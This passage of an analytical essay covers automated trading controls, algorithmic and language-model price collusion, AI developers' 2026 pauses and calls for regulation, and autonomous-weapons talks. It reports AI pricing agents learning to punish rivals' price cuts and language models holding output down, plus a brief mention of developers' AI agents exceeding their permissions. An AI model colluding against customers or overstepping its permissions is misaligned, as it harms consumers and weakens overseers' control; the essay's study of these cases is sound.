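After the crash, the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. The chairman of the SEC told Congress that these were trades in 286 securities, made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the last price before that period. So people could reverse part of the outcome the same day, but sales at 50% below the earlier price stood.

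Within about five weeks, US exchanges began to pause trading in a single share after a sharp move. These pauses were later replaced by a scheme called *limit up-limit down*, which prevents trades outside a band around the recent price and is covered in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019). The first version set the band at 5% for shares in the main indices and 10% for most others, measured over the previous five minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*. If the price stays at the edge of the band, trading in that share stops for five minutes. A separate rule halts the whole American share market when the S&P 500 has fallen 7%, 13% or 20% in a day, according to FinanceFeeds' *SEC approves NYSE proposal to require certain members to take part*.

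This is good evidence of standby control, because the rules bind every firm and people have seen them work. The market-wide halt stopped trading four times in March 2020, and each time trading resumed. Halts are triggered automatically because an official would be too slow to decide on one in the moment. People choose the thresholds beforehand and can change them afterwards, so they control the market much as they control a room's temperature by setting a thermostat.

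The control is limited, however. A halt gives people time to think, but they may still not know what a share is worth. On 16 March 2020 the S&P 500 closed 12% down despite a halt. On 24 August 2015 the single-share rule caused nearly 1,300 halts in fewer than 500 securities, and some of those halts made it harder for traders to value funds holding the affected shares. The exchanges later revised the rule.

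Halts also do nothing about the speed race. Budish and his co-authors propose *frequent batch auctions*, in which an exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then executes them together at a single price. A firm that is 5 millionths of a second faster than its rival would gain only when a batch closed after its order arrived but before its rival's did, about once in 20,000 times. Otherwise the firms would have to compete on price.

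No major regulator has required this. Cboe, an exchange operator, has run short auctions alongside continuous trading in Europe since 2015, but Taiwan's stock exchange replaced its auctions, held every few seconds, with continuous trading in 2020. The US SEC allowed the exchange IEX to delay incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second, but in 2020 it rejected a Cboe plan that would have delayed only some orders. Aquilina and colleagues find that regulators don't broadly agree on what to do.

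People clearly have the ability to end the race, since most large exchanges already run auctions when they open and close. Leaving it unused is a failure to act together, but the firms and the investors would want different agreements. In the example with six firms, a ban on faster connections would raise each firm's profit from 5 million to 10 million, while a batch auction would reduce that profit to zero by removing the prize. The firms might therefore welcome a speed limit and oppose the reform that would help investors most.

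### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Firms that delegate their pricing may have nothing to regret at all. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program saw only the prices from the previous round. For every combination of those prices and each price it could charge next, it kept an estimate of long-run profit. Usually it charged the price with the highest estimate, and sometimes it tried another at random. After each round it updated the estimate for the price it had charged:

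new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for next round)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ, set at 0.95, is the weight given to future profit. The formula has no term for cooperation, and the programs could communicate only through their prices.

In the main version, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. If each did the best it could in a single round, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92. Calvano and his co-authors scored profits on a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly), and the programs usually scored between 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.85, each firm earns about 44% more than under competition.

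The programs had also learned something like a threat. When the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a round, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to high prices over several rounds, so undercutting was unprofitable. The score fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. The experiment's main weakness is that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this behaviour, in a market where almost nothing else changed.

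Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu looked for the same effect in real prices, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). German petrol stations have to report every price change to a public database, and pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. The researchers did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. Stations with no nearby competitor did not raise their margins after adopting. In places with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted. If both did, margins rose by 28%, according to the researchers' 2020 working paper. The rise came about a year after adoption, which would be consistent with the software taking time to learn.

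This result is the opposite of the ten lenders' predicament. All ten lenders would have signed an agreement to stop delegating, but the owners of two petrol stations that earn more because both delegated would refuse to sign one. The two have in effect cooperated, so there is no collective-action failure between them, and drivers pay higher prices. Helping the firms make binding agreements would make matters worse, and prices might stay just as high even if the programs followed their owners' instructions more closely. If the public has lost some control over petrol prices, it is because competition, which used to limit them without any official having to act, now limits them less.

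These stations also cannot easily argue that they had to adopt the software. If a station's rival adopts it and margins stay the same, refusing to follow does not look ruinous. This is only an inference, because Assad and her co-authors had no evidence of what managers were thinking, and for many stations the brand's headquarters may have made the decision.

### Language models as competitors

Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that language models given ordinary instructions to pursue profit could keep prices above the competitive level, without needing hundreds of thousands of rounds. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) tested models in a *Cournot market*, where each firm decides how much to produce and the total determines the price. The models also chose how much to invest in cutting costs. They saw their own past decisions, the market's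 total output, and the resulting prices and profits, but not the formula linking them.

The models competed normally against programs that made the best response to recent output. When they competed against one another, they produced less and prices rose. The main text gives the highest price as up to 200% *of* the competitive price, or double, but the abstract gives it as 200% *above* that price, or triple. Deshpande and Jacobson doubt that the models were merely bad at the task, because investment decisions stayed close to the competitive benchmark while output did not. In markets with firms of different sizes, the medium and large firms held back output, while some small firms produced as much as before or more.

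They also tested a remedy in which a few of the largest firms always gave the best response to the market. Prices returned to competitive levels, even though the other firms still used language models. A regulator might therefore not have to control every firm. However, this result comes from a simulation, and real regulators would first have to know the best response.

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) uses a mathematical model to reach a similar conclusion about going back to human pricing. In each round, *N* sellers with no costs choose a price between 0 and 1, and the cheapest one gets all the customers. AI agents can hold the price at 1 by threatening to cut theirs if anyone undercuts them. Then one seller, whose profit is no higher than the median, returns to pricing by hand, using a simple strategy that does about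 as well in the long run as the best single fixed price would have done. The paper proves that the average market price then falls to at most (ln *N* + 1)/*N*.

| Number of sellers | Highest average price after one returns to manual pricing |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.10 |

A single seller that goes back to manual pricing can lower the price for everyone, whereas a single lender that brought back its loan officers would change little for most applicants. But no seller has a financial reason to switch back. Collina and colleagues assume that the AI agents' strategies are already in equilibrium, so no seller can gain more than a trivial amount by changing its own. The price reduction can also disappear if the agents detect which seller has switched and adapt to it.

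### Pricing software in court

American competition law prohibits rivals from agreeing on prices, but pricing programs that separately learn not to undercut one another may involve no agreement. So far, the main cases have concerned firms that use the same software supplier.

In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that RealPage used private data from competing landlords to help all of them charge more. RealPage denied wrongdoing and said that landlords could reject its recommendations. If landlords weighed each recommendation, they had not delegated in the sense used here, but the government alleged that RealPage pressed them to accept recommendations automatically. Under a settlement that the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competing landlords' private data to set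 current rents and could train its models on that data only if it was at least a year old.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), by contrast, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Las Vegas hotel guests because the hotels had bought the same pricing software separately, and the guests did not allege that it pooled the hotels' confidential data. In October 2025, California restricted companies from using shared pricing algorithms to limit competition, and New York banned software that coordinates rents between landlords. These laws suggest that the public can still set rules for pricing, though it is too early to know whether they lower prices. They would do little about two petrol stations whose separate programs learned the same pricing behaviour.

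It is also hard to hold anyone responsible in such a case because of how the programs learn. A manager may understand her own software's purpose without knowing that it has learned to punish a rival's price cuts, and the rival's manager sees only the other side of the pattern. A supplier that serves both firms is better placed to notice it. Responsibility is clearer in trading. Since 2010 the SEC has required brokers with direct access to the market to keep controls on their orders, and chief executives must certify these controls each year. When faulty software cost the broker Knight Capital about $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012, the SEC fined the firm for inadequate controls. Yet the regulators took almost five months to work out what had happened in the 2010 crash, and in 2012 the SEC ordered exchanges to build a common record of orders so that it could follow the whole market.

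### Verdicts on the two markets

Neither automated trading nor automated pricing is a good model of a whole economy. Regulators could halt share trading because they didn't depend on trading software to govern or enforce rules. Prices are also easy to measure, and exchanges can cancel a trade, whereas a wrongful refusal of credit may leave no trace. The evidence from these two markets doesn't test the gradual disempowerment argument's claim that trouble in one system spreads to others. Researchers have studied them partly because they are unusually well documented, so they may be easier to control than markets that nobody records.

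| | Automated trading | Automated pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The speed race is a prisoner's dilemma among firms. Automation itself has made trading cheaper. | Firms can gain together while customers lose, so there need be no collective-action failure among the firms. |
| Voluntariness | Mostly voluntary, though a firm that quotes prices all day could hardly compete by hand. | Probably voluntary. There is little direct evidence of firms' motives. |
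| Reversibility | People can halt trading and could end the speed race with auctions. A return to human traders would be much harder. | Firms can return to manual pricing, but may not want to. It is unclear how well regulators could detect separately learned collusion. |
| Tracking | Good for individual instructions, poor for investors' shared interest in ending the race. | Good for sellers' wish for profit, poor for customers' wish for lower prices. |
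| Tracing | Fairly good within firms and improving for the market as a whole. | Weak where programs learn separately, better where one supplier serves many firms. |
| Responsibility | Firms answer for their own controls, regulators and exchanges for the rules of the market. | Suppliers and users can answer for sharing data. Responsibility for separately learned collusion is unsettled. |
| Thinnest evidence | The cause of the 2010 crash, and the worldwide cost of racing. | Real-world collusion, which rests heavily on petrol stations whose use of software researchers had to infer. |

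## Testing the judgement on AI developers and states in 2026

The companies that build the most advanced AI often explain their decisions in public, which traders and petrol station owners rarely do when they automate. In 2026 several of these companies said competition was making them go faster than they thought wise, and governments argued over whether keeping people in charge of weapons would put their armies at too great a disadvantage. These statements are useful evidence of motive, although companies that lobby governments and sell shares word theirs carefully.

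Here, a developer delegates when it lets AI decide how to build the next AI, and a state delegates when it lets AI decide whom to attack. Incidents in which developers' AI agents exceeded their permissions prompted some of the events below, but those incidents involved active loss of control rather than voluntary delegation.

### How much research the developers delegate

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic puts its own share at over 80%, a figure repeated in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But writing code need not mean making decisions, since an engineer who tells a model what to write and then checks the result has delegated only the drafting.

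Anthropic came closer to measuring delegation in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern". By OpenAI's own measurements, this system can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. People still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

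Both companies reported these figures about themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to produce its ratings. Anthropic published its figures five days after Amodei called for a slowdown, and fast-rising figures support that call. Both companies' figures are reasonable evidence that delegation is growing but weak evidence of its extent.

Amodei distinguishes this kind of help from full *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. He thinks today's systems can't do that but may be able to soon. So the developers have handed over part of their research but say they can still take it back.

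### A dropped pledge and several pauses

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The new version dropped that commitment, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while less careful ones carried on.

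This is a better argument than the lenders' because it rests on everyone's safety rather than the company's profit. If a pause only lets a careless rival take the lead, it may achieve little. But any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and most probably do.

Even so, both companies stopped some of their work that year without waiting for their rivals. The table lists the main cases. The August entries come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and the first entry comes from a post by Amodei quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

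| When | What the company held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic: release of its Mythos model | About four months |
| August 2026 | OpenAI: some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
| August 2026 | Anthropic: riskier reinforcement learning exercises | Several weeks |
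| September 2026 | OpenAI: most training and testing of its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
| November 2026 | Anthropic: the first and most expensive stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |

A single developer can therefore stop a large part of its work for weeks or months and survive. How far it falls behind its rivals is harder to establish. OpenAI said in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that its September pause came at "a real competitive cost", and that it had made its decisions without knowing what standards its rivals applied. Amodei thinks his company gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos. He called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, released four advanced models between mid-October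 and 18 November.

The delay may be less damaging than it seems. Smaller research projects continued during it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time. Anthropic's share price rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

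Outsiders also can't check the delay. Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, points out that only Anthropic knew the original start date and that Anthropic will decide when its safeguards are good enough. The blog still believes the company postponed something, because Anthropic had told prospective investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

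None of these pauses tested whether the developers could take research back from AI. Stopping training for two weeks shows that a company can switch something off, but not that its staff could do the research unaided. Similarly, a lender that shuts down its software for an afternoon hasn't shown that it can judge loans itself.

The closest thing to such a test is a rule that Anthropic adopted in November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. The rule exempts safety work and does not stop researchers from using older models.

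Amodei wants Congress to require all leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days. In *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Parekh (2026) cites Reuters' observation that Anthropic's own wait is far shorter. Competition would explain the gap. If a company led its nearest rival by three months, waiting 90 days alone could use up the whole lead, while waiting 14 days would use up about a sixth of it at most. If every rival also waited 90 days, their order need not change, so the company has reason to keep its own wait short and ask for a law that requires everyone to wait longer.

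### Asking for a rule that binds everyone

Senior employees of several leading developers described the problem before their chief executives did. In July, they signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research.

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

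Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join them. He implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. If he is right, each firm's own caution is enough and there is no collective-action problem.

Six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to rivals slowing down together, because customers would then get less for their money, but not to a company slowing down by itself. The ten lenders could face the same complaint from borrowers who like the lower rates. Amodei had foreseen this problem and asked the government to mediate talks between rivals, or at least enable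 them.

Like the ten lenders, the developers may need the state's help to agree lawfully on a slower pace. So far the US government has offered only a voluntary accord, which the companies signed at the White House on 29 September.

On 30 November the companies asked again. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five elements for a law: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and a power to hold back models whose capabilities outrun their safeguards. OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people and warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding, which is close to what Kulveit and his co-authors argue. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article, notes that no new law was passed in the eleven weeks between Amodei's essays.

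These companies may face the lenders' dilemma. They say they would support a rule for everyone, as would a firm in either of the lenders' two bad cases. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, has another explanation. He calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, because large developers can absorb the cost of such rules and small ones can't. Amodei answers that the law should apply only to the leading developers, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. That weakens the objection, though a small company would still face the rules if it caught up.

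Amodei's position also differs from that of the ten lenders, who would all rather that nobody had delegated. He considers stopping AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and partly because he expects AI to bring great benefits. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. Until Amodei answers, his essays support the claim that developers are stuck in a race over speed, but not the claim that they regret building the technology.

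The shared harm may also depend differently on how many firms hold back. In the original lending case, each lender that held back made the others a little better off. Amodei argues that self-regulation is insufficient partly because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. If so, nine out of ten developers might gain little from being careful, and even a firm that trusted eight of its nine rivals would have reason to demand a law.

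A conditional promise could help if trust were the only obstacle. Anthropic made one earlier in the year when it pledged to slow down if all its rivals did. Tech Trenches dismissed it as a promise the company would never have to keep, since at least one rival would refuse. The November delay does not depend on rivals. But Anthropic describes its new measures as experiments and could end them whenever it likes, so a rival deciding whether to slow down can't rely on them for long.

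Verification is another obstacle. Mowshowitz finds that the companies have given evaluators access, but less than an employee could have, to protect trade secrets. A developer that asks for binding rules while limiting inspection is asking others to trust it about things they can't fully check. The request may still be sincere, since protecting secrets is an ordinary business motive.

### How far competition excuses the developers

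None of the developers has shown that it would fail if it slowed down. In November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares, and it also delayed its next model. On most philosophical accounts of forced choice, Anthropic and its well-funded rivals therefore continue voluntarily. A smaller developer that would run out of money during a 90-day wait has a stronger claim that it is forced to continue.

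The leaders also help create the pressure they complain about. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a company that adopts a good safety practice attracts staff and customers until others copy it. He says this works best for the company in front, and admits that being in front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff, because Anthropic draws other companies into both the race on safety and the race to be in front, and he considers Anthropic's own safety practices inadequate.

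The developers published the warnings themselves, so they cannot plead ignorance. They have a partial excuse because they asked for a law, as would a lender that delegated to AI and told the regulator why. They are still responsible for what they could do alone, such as opening their records to evaluators or waiting longer than 14 days. Congress and the White House are mainly responsible for the missing rule, because they can bind every American developer at once.

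That power also worries some critics. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei explains how to control AI but not the officials who could halt it. A law that restored collective control over AI research could leave most of that control with a few regulators. Such a law would be an improvement only if the public could hold them to account.

### Weapons that choose their targets

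States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. The latest talks ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. More than 100 states wanted a new treaty, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), but the 128 parties to the convention decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. They promised to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding.

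Accounts differ on who was responsible. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The activists quoted in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* also blame the United States, which did not support binding rules. But a consensus rule makes objectors easy to identify, so the problem of many hands is smaller here than in the lenders' case.

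The game these states are playing is harder to identify. An army gains from a drone that can pick its own target, because the drone keeps working when the enemy jams its link to the operator. The army gains this whatever the enemy does, as in the original ten-lender case. But the governments that build such drones may not want both sides to go without them, because they could expect to keep their lead. The harm would then fall mainly on civilians and weaker states.

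Their opposition to a treaty doesn't settle the matter, since a government that would welcome a ban might still reject one it could not verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, by Fujimoto and Benz (2026), explains why verification is difficult. Under a Cold War treaty, inspectors could measure neutron emissions to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Nobody has a comparable measurement for AI. Two physically identical drones may run different software, with one needing an operator's decision and the other deciding on its own.

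States at war can most credibly claim to be forced to delegate to AI, yet Ukraine was among those that supported or would have accepted a protocol. So military necessity alone does not explain who objected.

The states that want a treaty could also negotiate one without the others. Governments did this with landmines in 1997, after talks under the same convention had produced only weak limits. The willing majority was able to adopt a treaty, but it could not bind the United States, Russia or China, which stayed out.

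### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was probably the easiest promise for them to make, because neither country has much to gain from letting software launch a nuclear strike, and both have a great deal to lose if the other does. Their statement did not provide for inspections.

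It also covers only the final decision. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American programme, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, that uses AI to organise incoming information and speed up commanders' choices. One of its five lines of work is to bring in nuclear command and communications. A president could keep the sole power to order a launch and still depend on software for information about the attack he is answering, much as a regulator might learn about lending only from the lenders' own summaries.

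The United States and China went further in September 2026 by announcing a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. The two statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

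Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of launching a "major military operation". A general who personally orders an operation but lets drones choose every target would meet the requirement for a "major military operation", but perhaps not the one for "any military decisions". China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

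The US and China kept competing throughout. The US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the summit. Bessent argued that a technological lead was America's best defence against dangerous Chinese models, but that competition had nothing to do with keeping a person in charge of major operations. If both governments see the two as separate, they can agree on human control of weapons while competing in everything else. His claim that they are separate is less convincing for fast combat, where waiting for a person may lose the battle.

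### Why the US government won't slow down

At the meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation and anything else that could restrain AI. He argued that such measures might destroy the technology's enormous potential, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. He called AI almost entirely good, with some bad elements that needed careful handling. In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

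If we take this at face value, Trump is not caught in a dilemma. Unlike the ten lenders, he says he would refuse an enforceable agreement. In his view, the benefits of fast development exceed the shared harm, and the main danger is losing the lead. The developers who want a law disagree with him about those payoffs. Evidence about the risks might resolve that disagreement, but promises and inspections would not.

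Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Xi spoke at the same summit in favour of coordination to prevent risks. A country that is behind has its own reasons to recommend restraint to the leading country, so his words do not establish that China would slow down if the United States did.

### Unused or shrinking?

The evidence that developers could still coordinate is strong. There are few of them, their leaders talk to one another in public, and two have shown that they can halt major work. They have also outlined a law that Congress could pass. For now, their case looks like a failure to act together, and the American government seems to share in that failure because it has declined to impose a rule.

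The best evidence that the ability is shrinking is the rapid rise in the share of research that Claude leads. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If Congress takes two years to pass a law, companies' staff may by then be used to supervising research they no longer do themselves. However, a larger share of AI-led work does not prove that people have forgotten how to do it. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and more than 100 others are to follow, so it evidently still employs many people who understand how its models are made.

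Coordination is also harder if more parties have to take part. Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are, in most cases, no more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A single 90-day wait imposed only on American companies would be shorter than that lead, but waits before several successive models could use it up unless China adopted a similar rule. Models that anyone can download and modify are even harder to bring under an agreement.

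The evidence on weapons is mixed. The talks have not collapsed, and activists say that armed drones have chosen targets independently in only a few conflicts, so most armies still have people who choose targets. But New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, and the next deadline in Geneva is two years away. Each year of use gives more armies equipment and training that a ban would make worthless. The states could still agree, but some of the most powerful do not appear to want to, and describing that only as a failure to coordinate would be misleading.

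A company could reduce much of the uncertainty about developers by having one team work for a month without AI, on problems like those it now gives to Claude, and letting outside evaluators compare the results. Repeating this experiment every year would show whether its researchers were losing the ability to do the work themselves. It would cost far less than delaying a new model by six weeks, and no rival would have to agree first.
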